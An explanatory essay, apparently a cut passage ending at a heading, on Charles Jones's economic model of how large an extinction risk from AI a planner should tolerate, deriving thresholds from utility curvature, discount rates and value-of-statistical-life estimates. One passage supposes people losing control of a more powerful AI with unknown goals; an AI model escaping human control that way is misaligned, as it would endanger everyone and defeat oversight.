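# How the tolerable risk of extinction from AI depends on the value placed on being alive

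## The gamble and the quantities needed to judge it

Some economists who study long-run growth treat advanced artificial intelligence as a gamble with two outcomes. In one, AI takes over much of the work of invention, and consumption per person (the goods and services an average person uses in a year) multiplies within a few decades. In the other, AI kills everyone. The tolerable extinction risk, δ*, is the one-time probability of extinction at which a planner is indifferent between adopting AI and doing without it. The planner is an imaginary decision-maker who adds up everyone's well-being and picks the option with the higher expected total. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the best-known version of this problem, the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones asked under what conditions society should continue with AI and when it should stop.

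The possible gain from AI is large by historical standards. American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the internet changed that rate for long. Jones supposes that AI raises it to 10%. Forty years of growth at that rate would multiply incomes more than fiftyfold, whereas American output per person only doubled over the past forty years, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

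In a talk that appears in the San Francisco Fed's *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones described two ways AI could cause extinction. Somebody might use an AI system to design a virus far deadlier than smallpox, or people might lose control of an intelligence more powerful than they are, with goals they do not know. The arithmetic is the same for both. An AI capable of transforming the economy is probably also the kind most likely to be capable of ending humanity, so the planner cannot assume that the growth will arrive without the risk.

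Jones calls this the Oppenheimer question, after the film about the first atomic bomb. In it, physicists calculate whether the test might ignite the atmosphere and report that the chance is really small. Jones (2025) asks how small is small enough, and offers 1% and 10% as possible answers in the slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. To choose between such numbers, the planner has to value three outcomes on the same scale: being dead, living as people do now, and living with whatever AI could deliver.

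### Yearly utility and its ceiling

Yearly utility, u(c), measures how good a year of life is for a person who consumes c, where c = 1 is average American consumption today, around $40,000. More consumption always adds to utility, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The curvature, γ, determines how quickly that addition shrinks. When consumption doubles, the utility added by one more dollar falls to half of what it was if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

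Jones uses a function that is standard in macroeconomics and finance, plus a constant:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

When γ is exactly 1 the second term becomes log c, the natural logarithm of consumption. The constant ū is the intercept.

When γ = 2, the second term is −1/c, which equals −1 at today's consumption, −1/2 at twice that and −1/4 at four times. The first doubling of consumption therefore adds 1/2 to utility, the second adds 1/4 and the third adds 1/8. These gains never sum to more than 1, so utility approaches ū but never exceeds it. This utility ceiling exists for every γ above 1. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, because every doubling adds the same amount, about 0.69.

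The ceiling matters most for a singularity, which in these models is the limiting case where AI delivers infinite consumption at once. With γ above 1, infinite consumption is worth only a finite amount, ū a year. Jones illustrates this by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television.

Before the debate about AI, Hall and Jones used this function in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007) to explain why Americans devote a growing share of their resources to medicine. As people get richer, a third car adds little to their well-being, but an extra year of life stays valuable, so they spend a larger share of their income on living longer.

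### Why death needs a number

In most of economics, the intercept doesn't affect which choice is best. Someone deciding how much to save for next year compares plans of equal length, and adding a constant to every year's utility raises each plan's total by the same amount. The intercept does affect life-and-death decisions, because they change the number of years in which it is added. Hall and Jones credit the economist Sherwin Rosen with pointing this out in 1988.

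Suppose, for example, that γ is 2, that lifetime utility is years lived times yearly utility, and that someone may choose between 80 years at today's consumption and 70 years at double that. With an intercept of 7, the longer life scores 80 × 6 = 480 and the richer one 70 × 6.5 = 455, so the person chooses the longer life. With an intercept of 3, the scores are 160 and 175, so the person chooses the richer life. The choice changes because being alive is worth less in the second case, even though the taste for consumption is the same.

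A gamble on extinction has the same structure, and judging it requires a utility for being dead. Jones sets this utility at zero and calls the choice a free normalization. He is right in a narrow sense, because the planner's decision depends only on the distances between outcomes. If death scores 0, present life 6 and the best possible life 7, adding 100 to all three leaves the decision unchanged, because present life is still 6 above death and 1 below the best possible life.

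The gap in utility between death and present life cannot be chosen arbitrarily, however. With death at zero, γ at 2 and no intercept, yearly utility is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. Everyone, however rich, would be better off dead, and AI's power to kill everyone would count in its favour. Jones (2013) adds the intercept ū in *Life and Growth* for this reason. Even then, utility is negative for the very poor. Jones remarks that the threshold is very low for plausible parameters and leaves it aside. With γ at 2 and an intercept of 7, it is one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and many people live on less than that without preferring death. The function is perhaps best read as describing people near or above the American average.

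### Putting a figure on a year of life

People do not report their utility, so economists infer how much better present life is than death from what people pay to avoid danger. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives this example. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million and prevent one death on average, so the VSL is $10 million. The VSL applies to small risks, and the agency stresses that it does not estimate what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

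Jones starts from a VSL of about $10 million, in line with what he reports American agencies using, though estimates differ a good deal. A 40-year-old who can expect 40 more years is then worth $250,000 a year. Divide by yearly consumption of $40,000 and the result is 6.25, which Jones rounds to 6. This is the value of a year of life, v. In symbols,

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar at consumption c. The numerator is the utility of living the year. Dividing by u′(c) turns it into money, and dividing by c expresses that money in years of consumption.

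A value of 6 is possible even though nobody can spend six times their consumption to buy a year, because the conversion uses the worth of the last dollar, which buys something dispensable. The first dollars of the year buy food and shelter and are worth far more, and living the year brings all of them. Jones compares this extra worth to consumer surplus, the gap between what a buyer would have paid for something and its price.

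Choosing a VSL and a curvature γ also determines the intercept, so it doesn't have to be guessed separately. At today's consumption of 1, marginal utility is 1 for any γ, so yearly utility today equals v, or 6. For γ = 2 that means ū − 1 = 6, and the intercept is 7. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), a summary of Jones's paper for non-economists, gives 6.5 for γ = 3, where the intercept is also the ceiling on yearly utility. In the logarithmic case the intercept is 6.

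Economists infer the VSL from people's choices about risks they face individually, in cars or at work, so applying it to extinction requires another assumption. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person faces a 10% chance of death either way. Jones grants that many people instinctively disagree.

### What the planner stakes and what the planner can win

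The table shows yearly utility for the three curvatures, all with v equal to 6 today. One unit is the value of a year's consumption at today's level, counting each dollar at what an extra dollar is worth today.

| Outcome | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consumption as today | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice today's | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| Ten times today's | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.50 |
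| 55 times today's | 10.01 | 6.98 | 6.50 |
| Infinite consumption | no limit | 7 | 6.50 |

A planner who adopts AI risks losing the utility of present life, measured relative to death, for a chance to move from present utility towards the ceiling. In the middle column, the possible loss is 6 and the largest possible gain is 1. A tenfold rise in consumption achieves nine-tenths of that gain. If only one year counted and consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, the planner would need survival to be at least six times as likely as extinction, even if AI made consumption infinite. The full formula for δ* makes the same comparison over all future years and allows for the growth that would happen without AI.

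Raising the intercept ū by 1 moves both present life and the ceiling 1 further above death. The gap between them depends only on γ and present consumption, so it does not change. A higher value of being alive therefore increases what the planner can lose but not what the planner can gain. A planner who believes that life today is only slightly better than death has little to lose and will take large risks for higher consumption. One who believes that life is already very good will refuse the same bet, even if the two agree on what AI could produce and on how quickly extra consumption loses its worth.

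### Where Jones's paper came from, and its two set-ups

Jones had already studied a version of this bet that did not involve AI. *Life and Growth* opens with what he calls a Russian roulette model, in which each generation decides whether to do research that will probably raise its consumption but has a small chance of killing it. To a close approximation, research is worth doing when the growth it brings exceeds the probability of disaster multiplied by v. If v is 6, research with a 1% chance of death must raise consumption by about 6% to be worth doing. When γ is 1 or more, v rises with consumption, so each generation needs a larger gain than the last to accept the same risk, and in this model society eventually stops doing research.

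According to SIEPR, the AI paper began as a back-of-the-envelope calculation that Jones did out of curiosity, and the answers surprised him. He presented it in May 2023 in a Princeton lecture series, which Markus' Academy (2023) summarised. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the working paper that November, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Jones wanted to show which economic forces raise or lower the tolerable risk, not to tell governments whether to shut AI down. He says in the working paper that an exact answer would depend on parameters nobody can measure precisely, and in the San Francisco talk he called his model a toy model.

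The paper contains two set-ups with different decisions. In the one-time gamble, the planner chooses whether to adopt AI. If the planner adopts it, everyone dies at once with probability δ. Otherwise, consumption grows at 10% a year from then on, or jumps to infinity in the singularity case. Jones also considers an AI that lowers death rates. If the planner rejects AI, consumption continues to grow at 2% a year. The planner adopts AI when δ is below a threshold, δ*. Calculating this threshold doesn't require an estimate of how dangerous AI really is, and readers can compare the result with their own estimate.

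In the other set-up, risk accumulates with use, and the planner decides how long to run AI. Jones also writes δ for this risk, but it is a yearly rate, so I call it the annual hazard, h, here. After T years of use at growth rate g, consumption has risen by a factor of e^(gT) and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−hT). With growth of 10% and a hazard of 1%, ten years of AI multiply consumption by 2.7 and leave a 90% chance of survival. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at the outset and that survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

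This second calculation does need a figure for the danger, and Jones tries hazards of 1% and 2% a year, which he describes as "completely made up" but "illustrative". The 10% growth rate is not a forecast either. Jones chose it to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Of the main inputs, he ties only the value of a year of life to observed behaviour.

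## Computing the tolerable risk from the value of a year of life

In the one-time gamble, a planner who rejects AI gets U₀, the total utility of a future in which consumption grows at its usual 2% a year. A planner who adopts AI gets a larger total, U₁, if humanity survives, and zero if it doesn't, because death has a utility of zero. Survival has a probability of 1 − δ, so adopting AI is worth (1 − δ) · U₁ on average. At the tolerable risk, δ*, the two options are equally good:

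(1 − δ*) · U₁ = U₀

Rearranging gives δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁. If the ordinary future is worth 95% as much as the future with AI, the planner accepts a risk of up to 5%. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) interprets U₀/U₁ as the lowest chance of survival at which AI is still worth developing. The number of people alive today multiplies both totals, so it cancels out of the ratio.

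### Lifetime value and consumption gain

The same condition is easier to interpret with two other quantities. Lifetime value, L, is the value of the future without AI, which is U₀. The consumption gain, G, is the value of AI's extra growth if all goes well, which is U₁ − U₀. Both are in years of current consumption per person alive today. Substituting them into the condition gives

(1 − δ*) · (L + G) = L

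and therefore

δ* = G / (L + G)

G is in the denominator because extinction would destroy both the ordinary future and the improvement AI would have made to it. At the threshold, the expected loss from extinction, δ* · (L + G), equals the gain from AI, G, so the odds of extinction to survival are G to L. When L is nine times G, the planner adopts AI only if survival is at least nine times as likely as extinction, which means a risk of 10% or less.

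To compute L and G, the planner first works out how far present life is below the utility ceiling, then adds up utility over all future years.

### How close present life is to the ceiling

Yearly utility today equals v, the value of a year of life. For γ above 1, that means

v = ū − 1/(γ − 1)

so the intercept is

ū = v + 1/(γ − 1)

Dividing v by the intercept, which is also the utility ceiling, gives present life as a share of the best possible life:

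v/ū = (γ − 1)v / (1 + (γ − 1)v)

When v = 6 and γ = 2, people at average American consumption already have 6/7, or about 86%, of the utility that infinite consumption could give them. If γ = 3 instead, they have 12/13, or about 92%. The remaining share is 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v), which is 1/7 in the first case and 1/13 in the second.

By contrast, when utility is close to logarithmic, with a γ of 1.01, the ceiling is 106 and present life is only 6% of the way up to it. The VSL determines how far present life is above death, but both ceilings come from extrapolating the utility formula to levels of consumption that no one has had.

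Houlden reports an objection by the economist Philip Trammell to this extrapolation. New medicines, foods and electronics may let someone with unlimited wealth live better today than they could have a thousand years ago. If so, the ceiling rises as people invent new products, and one calibrated to today's products may be too low for a future with AI.

### Adding up the future

The planner gives less weight to later years. Jones combines three influences on that weight into the effective discount rate:

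R = ρ − b + m

Here ρ is time preference, the rate at which the planner discounts well-being merely because it comes later. The birth rate, b, lowers R because births add people whose utility counts, and the mortality rate, m, raises R because deaths remove people. Jones sets both ρ − b and m at 1%, so R is 2%. A mortality rate of 1% means a life expectancy of 100 years. With R at 2%, a year of utility 35 years from now counts half as much as one today, and all future years together count as much as 50 years (1/R) at full weight.

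Houlden describes a version of the model in which individuals discount their own futures at a separate rate. The calculation here follows the 2023 working paper, which uses R as the only discount rate.

If consumption starts at 1 and grows at rate g, utility t years from now is

ū − e^(−(γ−1)gt) / (γ − 1)

The second term is the shortfall, the distance between that year's utility and the ceiling. Growth shrinks the shortfall at a rate of (γ − 1)g a year. Discounting every year at R and adding up the results gives

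U(g) = ū/R − 1 / ((γ − 1)(R + (γ − 1)g))

The first term is the value of living at the ceiling from today on. The second is the total discounted shortfall, which shrinks as growth speeds up. The sum is finite only if R is above zero.

### The baseline with a curvature of 2

For a γ of 2, the intercept is 7 and the value of living at the ceiling forever is 7/0.02, or 350. The shortfall depends on growth:

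- Without AI, consumption grows at 2%, and the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25. L is therefore 350 − 25 = 325.
- With AI, consumption grows at 10%, and the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3. The total is 341.7, so G is 341.7 − 325 = 16.7.

The tolerable risk is 16.7/341.7, or 4.9%. Survival has to be at least 19.5 times as likely as extinction.

If a year's consumption is $40,000, L is $13 million and G is about $670,000 per person alive today. The $13 million covers the rest of that person's life and a share of the lives of everyone born later, but it is only 30% more than the $10 million VSL, which covers one person's remaining years. The threshold is low mainly because the gain is small. The planner doesn't place an enormous value on humanity's long-term future, since a 2% discount rate gives the distant future little weight.

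The next table shows why the gain is small. It gives consumption as multiples of today's level and undiscounted utilities for single years.

| Years from now | Consumption without AI | Consumption with AI | Utility without AI | Utility with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 6.18 | 6.63 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 55 | 6.55 | 6.98 | 0.43 |
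| 100 | 7.4 | 22,026 | 6.86 | 7.00 | 0.14 |

AI's advantage in yearly utility peaks after about 20 years and then shrinks, even though the gap in consumption keeps growing. After a century, people with AI consume almost 3,000 times as much as people without it, but their utility is only 2% higher because both groups are close to the ceiling on utility.

The calculation assumes growth of 10% a year forever, but when γ is 2, growth in the distant future has little effect on the answer, because about 70% of G comes from the first 40 years.

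### When AI makes consumption infinite

In a singularity, the shortfall disappears at once and the total with AI is ū/R. The consumption gain is then the whole of the shortfall that would have existed without AI. Dividing that shortfall by ū/R gives

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/R)

where g₀ is growth without AI. The first factor is the share of the ceiling that present life has not reached. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, this factor alone would be the threshold. With v at 6 and γ at 2, it is 1/7, or 14.3%.

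The second factor accounts for ordinary growth, which would close part of the gap anyway. With γ at 2, the shortfall today is 1 a year. If consumption never grew, it would add up to 50 over the discounted future. Growth of 2% cuts this to 25, so ordinary growth provides half the benefit of the singularity without any risk of extinction. The second factor is 1/2, and the threshold is 1/14, or 7.1%. Calculating the threshold from L and G gives the same answer, 25/350.

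Infinite consumption from now on is worth 25 years of current consumption, or $1 million per person, when valued at today's marginal dollar. Growth of 10% provides two-thirds of that. Other growth rates give similar thresholds. The planner would accept a 3.2% risk if AI raised growth only to 5%, and a 6.3% risk if it raised growth to 30%. Houlden cites a tentative 2021 estimate by Tom Davidson of a 30% chance that growth will exceed 30% for at least ten years before 2100. If γ is 2, a 10% risk is too high whether or not Davidson's estimate is right.

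Trammell's objection would change this conclusion if AI could raise the ceiling on yearly utility. Suppose a singularity brought goods that no ordinary economy would invent, and that they raised the ceiling from 7 to 8. The total with AI would be 8 × 50, or 400, and G would rise from 25 to 75. The planner would then accept a risk of 19%. Raising the ceiling by one unit matters far more than the difference between 10% growth and infinite consumption, and we can't infer from the VSL whether AI could raise it.

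### How the answer changes with curvature

The next table repeats the calculation for other curvatures. In each case v is 6, R is 2%, ordinary growth is 2%, and AI has no effect on mortality.

| γ | Intercept ū | L | G with 10% growth | δ* with 10% growth | G with a singularity | δ* with a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 349.5 | 188.6 | 35.0% | 4,950.5 | 93.4% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 333.3 | 38.1 | 10.3% | 66.7 | 16.7% |
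| 2 | 7 | 325.0 | 16.7 | 4.9% | 25.0 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 316.7 | 6.1 | 1.9% | 8.3 | 2.6% |

Jones reports thresholds for curvatures of 1.01, 2 and 3, and all six of his figures without mortality gains match these. (He also gives thresholds for an AI that halves mortality, and those are much higher.)

Curvature affects the threshold almost entirely through the gain, G. Between the top and bottom rows, L falls by less than a tenth, while G with 10% growth falls by a factor of 31. Raising v by one unit adds 50 to L at every curvature and leaves G unchanged.

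A higher γ reduces the gain from a singularity because it puts present life closer to the ceiling and makes ordinary growth close the remaining gap faster. With γ at 3, growth of 2% shrinks the gap by 4% a year, so the second factor falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Multiplying it by 1/13 gives 1/39, or 2.6%.

The tolerable risk falls most steeply between curvatures of 1 and 2. harsimony puts people's measured curvature at around 1.5, a value for which Jones gives no results. With 10% growth, a curvature of 1.5 gives a tolerable risk of 10.3%, about twice the figure for a curvature of 2. Changing the curvature from 1.5 to 2 affects the tolerable risk more than replacing 10% growth with a singularity does at either curvature. The commonly quoted tolerable risks of a few percent require a curvature of about 2 or more.

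### The logarithmic case

With γ at exactly 1, utility has no ceiling, and the planner needs a different sum. Yearly utility t years from now is v + gt, because log consumption rises by g every year. Its discounted total is

U(g) = v/R + g/R²

In the baseline, this is 350 without AI and 550 with it. The gain is 200, and the tolerable risk is 200/550, or 36%. Jones's 35% is slightly lower because he uses a curvature of 1.01 to approximate the logarithmic case.

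This number depends on gains in the distant future. AI's advantage in yearly utility is 0.08t, so it keeps growing instead of shrinking as it does when γ is 2. The first 40 years provide 19% of the gain, and 41% comes after the first century, when consumption is more than 22,000 times today's. A planner who accepts the 36% threshold must believe that raising consumption from 22,000 to 44,000 times today's level is as valuable as doubling it now.

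With logarithmic utility, a singularity raises the threshold to 100%, because infinite consumption gives infinite utility and any chance of survival above zero is enough. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that a large economics literature focuses on γ above 1. In his San Francisco Fed talk, he said he realized from the one-in-three answer for 10% growth that his own preferences were not logarithmic, because he would never take such a risk.

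That is a reasonable way to test a utility function, but it makes the calculation partly circular. A planner who rejects logarithmic utility because its threshold is too high has used an opinion about tolerable risk to choose the curvature, so the low threshold that follows partly reflects that opinion. harsimony offers a reason to reject logarithmic utility that does not involve extinction. In finance, investing as if utility were logarithmic leads to very risky portfolios, perhaps because the method is sensitive to mistakes in the estimated probabilities.

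In his talk, Jones also gave thresholds of 2% for a curvature of 2 and 0.5% for a curvature of 3, both well below the working paper's figures in the table. A lower discount rate could explain the difference, but it would also raise the logarithmic threshold above one-half, and he put that threshold at one-third. The working paper's figures are safer to use because readers can recompute them from its stated inputs.

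### Ordinary growth and the discount rate

The baseline assumes that the economy would keep growing at 2% without AI. In his talk, Jones raised the possibility that growth might slow unless AI or some other big idea comes along, because new ideas are getting harder to find. Slower growth would make the future without AI worse, so there would be more to gain from AI. If growth without AI were 1%, the threshold for a γ of 2 would rise from 4.9% to 7.3%. If it were zero, the threshold would be 12.2%, so a planner who expects stagnation without AI should accept more than twice the baseline risk.

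The discount rate has a similar effect on a singularity. Markus' Academy explains that higher discounting or mortality raises the threshold because it is as if people had less time to enjoy infinite consumption. An impatient planner wants the high consumption now and, unlike a patient one, gives little weight to the later years in which ordinary growth would have caught up. Houlden similarly argues that steady growth will make later generations richer anyway, so giving them more weight improves the future without AI by more than it improves the singularity.

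Jones tests this by lowering ρ − b to −0.45%, which reduces R to 0.55%. The singularity threshold then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% when γ is 3. When γ is 2, G rises from 25 to 39, but L rises from 325 to 1,234. As R approaches zero, L grows without limit while G approaches 50, so the tolerable risk goes to zero.

With logarithmic utility and 10% growth, patience instead raises the tolerable risk. AI's advantage grows every year, so it is worth more to a planner who gives more weight to distant years. At an R of 0.55%, the tolerable risk rises from 36% to 60%. Concern for the far future is therefore a reason for caution only when the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough.

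The baseline threshold does not depend heavily on counting people not yet born. Suppose that births and deaths are both 1% a year and that time preference is 2%, which is one way to get the baseline R of 2%. A planner who counted only people alive today would leave out births and use an R of 3%. For a γ of 2, the threshold would rise from 4.9% to 5.5% with 10% growth, and from 7.1% to 8.6% with a singularity.

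## Choosing a plausible range for the value of a year of life

All the thresholds so far use a v of 6, which Jones derived from a VSL of $10 million, 40 remaining years and $40,000 of yearly consumption. Economists' estimates of the VSL differ severalfold, there is more than one way to spread it over a lifetime, and Americans now consume much more than $40,000 a year. Each of these can change v by several units.

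### Updating the inputs

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what share of national income the United States should spend on making AI safer, and its answer also depends on what a life is worth. Jones keeps the VSL at $10 million but divides it by a newer figure for consumption, $56,000 per American in 2023. The rest of an average American's life is then worth about 180 years of consumption. Spread over the 40 years remaining, that makes v about 4.5.

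The value fell from 6 to 4.5 because Jones updated consumption and left the VSL unchanged, not because Americans value their lives less. Consumption and the VSL tend to rise together. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) raises the official VSL each year in line with prices and real incomes. The official VSL was $9.9 million for 2016 and $10.2 million for 2017, when consumption per person was close to $40,000. For 2023 it was $13.2 million, which gives 5.9 when divided by 40 years and consumption of $56,000 per person. The 2024 figure of $13.7 million gives 6.1 with the same consumption. So 6 is still about right for anyone who trusts the official VSL, while 4.5 suits someone who thinks the true VSL is still around $10 million.

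Jones calls $10 million a conservative choice because it excludes any improvement AI might make to people's lives. He also tests lifetime values from 90 to 270 years of consumption, which correspond to a v between 2.3 and 6.8.

Dividing by American GDP per person, which is about $85,000, instead of by consumption would lower v from 4.5 to 2.9. Consumption is the better match because the utility function takes consumption as its input and much of GDP is investment. But people also benefit from government spending on schools, courts and police, and including it would raise the denominator somewhat above $56,000 and lower v somewhat.

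With 40 years and $56,000, every $2.24 million of VSL adds 1 to v.

### Spreading a lifetime's value over its years

Dividing by 40 assumes that people care as much about a year of life at 79 as about the coming one. Government agencies usually assume that they care less about later years. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) explains how the US Department of Health and Human Services discounts those years. A 40-year-old can expect 40.7 more years. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, they add up to the equivalent of 23.1 years at full weight, and at 7% they add up to 13.7. The department divides its VSL by the discounted total, which values a year of life at $611,000 with a 3% discount rate and $1.03 million with 7%. Discounting raises v because the total value of the remaining years is fixed, so if the distant years account for less of it, the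 near ones must account for more. Dividing Jones's 180 years of consumption by the same discounted totals gives a v of 7.8 at 3% and 13.1 at 7%.

The 7% rate is hard to defend here because it approximates the return on private capital, which doesn't measure how much people care about their own old age.

Another route skips the division and sets lifetime value, L, equal to 180 directly. With γ at 2, R at 2% and ordinary growth of 2%, the formula for L simplifies to

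L = 50v + 25

Setting L to 180 gives a v of 3.1. (With v at 6, the same formula gives the baseline L of 325, so Jones's two papers imply quite different values for the future.)

This value of v is lower than 4.5 for two reasons. First, the planner counts all future years, discounted at 2%, and these add up to 50 years at full weight instead of 40. That alone would lower v from 4.5 to 3.6. Second, growth makes later years richer and therefore better, which accounts for the 25 in the formula. Present years must then be worth less for the total to stay at 180, so v falls to 3.1.

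The direct route is exact only if the planner leaves out births, because L includes people who will be born later and a VSL doesn't. In the earlier example with births and deaths both at 1% a year, the planner discounts at 2%, but someone alive today discounts their own future at 3%. With γ at 2, the value of that one life is

ū/0.03 − 1/0.05

Setting this to 180 gives an intercept of 6 and a v of 5. The planner's L is then 275, of which 95 comes from people not yet born.

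Even this version is odd, because a constant mortality rate of 1% gives a 40-year-old another 100 years of life on average. A person with exactly 40 years left, a time preference of 1% and consumption growing at 2% would have a v of 5.2. The next table lists these results, all calculated from a lifetime value of 180 years of consumption.

| How the 180 years of consumption are spread | v |
|---|---|
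| Over all future years at an R of 2%, no births | 3.1 |
| Over 40 equal years | 4.5 |
| Over one life, discounted at 3% including mortality, with growth | 5.0 |
| Over exactly 40 years, discounted at 1%, with growth | 5.2 |
| Over 23.1 discounted years (3%), no growth | 7.8 |
| Over 13.7 discounted years (7%), no growth | 13.1 |

The two rows near 5 fit Jones's model best, because they include growth and count only the years of the person whose VSL it is. Simply dividing by 40 gives a similar value, mostly by luck, because ignoring discounting makes v too low and this partly offsets the error from ignoring growth, which makes v too high.

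### What wages and surveys show

Most American estimates of the VSL come from wages. Suppose one job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more than a similar, safer job. Workers who take it are accepting $1,000 for that risk, which implies a VSL of $10 million. Similar jobs are hard to find, because dangerous work also causes non-fatal injuries and may be dirtier or attract workers with fewer options. Careful studies therefore use a full census of workplace deaths and control for the rate of non-fatal injuries.

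Researchers can instead survey people about what they would pay for a small reduction in some risk. Surveys can cover risks that have no market, such as pollution, but respondents don't actually have to pay. Aldy and Viscusi (2025), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reduction Benefits of Federal Regulations*, prefer wage studies for accidental deaths and see a role for surveys when the risk is cancer or another long illness.

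The largest collection of both kinds of study is *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It gathers more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries. Its main results use about 2,400 of those estimates, all from 2009 or later. The OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* describes the statistical model, which gives less weight to imprecise estimates. The model also allows for true differences between studies and between methods, so a paper that reports dozens of similar numbers doesn't dominate the average. For the United States, the average from 38 studies is $7.2 million, with a 95% confidence interval of $5.4 million to $8.9 million.

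Across all countries, surveys give an average of $5.1 million and observed choices give $5.7 million. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses, though in older studies observed choices gave much higher values than surveys did.

The average income of the people in these studies differs from the national average, so the OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* adjusts for income and gives $8.5 million for the United States, in 2022 dollars. If that value is spread equally over 40 years, v is about 3.8.

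Analysts now have several competing meta-analyses to choose from. Banzhaf's *The Value of Statistical Life* combines them into a single distribution, with weights that users can change. The central VSL is $7.0 million, with a 90% interval from $2.4 million to $11.2 million. This interval reflects the uncertainty better than the OECD's narrower one, which describes the average of the studies and leaves out much of the disagreement about which studies to average.

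### The official values in 2026

The U.S. government has no single value of a statistical life (VSL). The Department of Transportation's current VSL is $14.2 million, for analyses in 2025 dollars. The Department of Health and Human Services uses $14.1 million for deaths in 2026, with low and high values of $6.6 million and $21.5 million. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* notes that White House guidance from 2003 mentions academic estimates from $1 million to $10 million but doesn't recommend one.

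Both departments' figures are well above the averages from recent research, probably mainly because the underlying studies are old. For 2022, the Department of Transportation's value was $12.5 million, almost 50% higher than the OECD's $8.5 million. Kearsley explains that the health department took a range of $4.2 million to $13.7 million (in 2013 dollars) from a literature review and has since raised it by about 55% for inflation and income growth. The Department of Transportation also updates a method from 2013. The increases since then reflect changes in prices and earnings, not new evidence that people have become more careful with their lives.

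The next table converts these VSLs into values of v, using consumption of $56,000 throughout. Because the VSLs come from different years, the results may be off by about a tenth. The values based on Banzhaf's older figures would be somewhat higher with consumption from the same year.

| Source | VSL ($ million) | v over 40 equal years | v at a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | 14.2 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
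| Kearsley, central | 14.1 | 6.3 | 10.9 |
| Kearsley, low | 6.6 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Kearsley, high | 21.5 | 9.6 | 16.6 |
| OECD, United States | 8.5 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| Banzhaf, central | 7.0 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Banzhaf, low end | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Banzhaf, high end | 11.2 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

American regulators have argued a good deal about these numbers in 2026, but little about how large the VSL is. In January, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on deaths from fine particles and ozone. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) points out that this in effect values those health benefits at zero. Newsday quotes W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method four decades ago, calling a zero value "unprecedented".

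The agency's stated reason is uncertainty, including about how many deaths the pollution causes. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) reply in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the agency has published uncertainty ranges for decades and still reports its estimates of what regulations cost, which are also uncertain. Doubts about how many people a pollutant kills don't affect v, which concerns what people would pay to avoid a known risk.

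In February, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its VSL guidance and returned to its earlier method, partly because the guidance, adopted in 2024, appeared to inflate benefits to justify regulation. This complaint concerns one agency's departure from the others, and the commission says its earlier method is consistent with theirs.

### Reasons to think the estimates are too low

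Payson, Dwyer and Payson criticise the wage method itself in their 2026 discussion paper, *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)*. When a job becomes more dangerous, workers want more pay, but employers respond to the higher cost by hiring fewer workers. The wage therefore rises by less than most workers would have needed. In their model, the observed gap in pay equals the required compensation only if employers hire the same number of workers at any wage.

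The pay gap between dangerous jobs, such as fishing, and safer ones shows how much extra pay was enough for the last worker hired, but not how much the people who stayed away would have wanted. Those people may value their safety much more, and a planner deciding about extinction has to count them too.

Payson and colleagues also question whether workers know the risks they run, since regulators employ experts to discover hazards that ordinary people don't know about. Workers who underestimate a danger will accept too little pay for it, which again makes the VSL too low, though it will be too high if they overestimate the danger. And workers desperate for a job may take a dangerous one at low pay, which explains why some data show risky jobs paying less than safe ones. These arguments are a reason to extend the range upwards, but none comes with a corrected VSL to show how far.

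### Very low estimates and Rosen's floor

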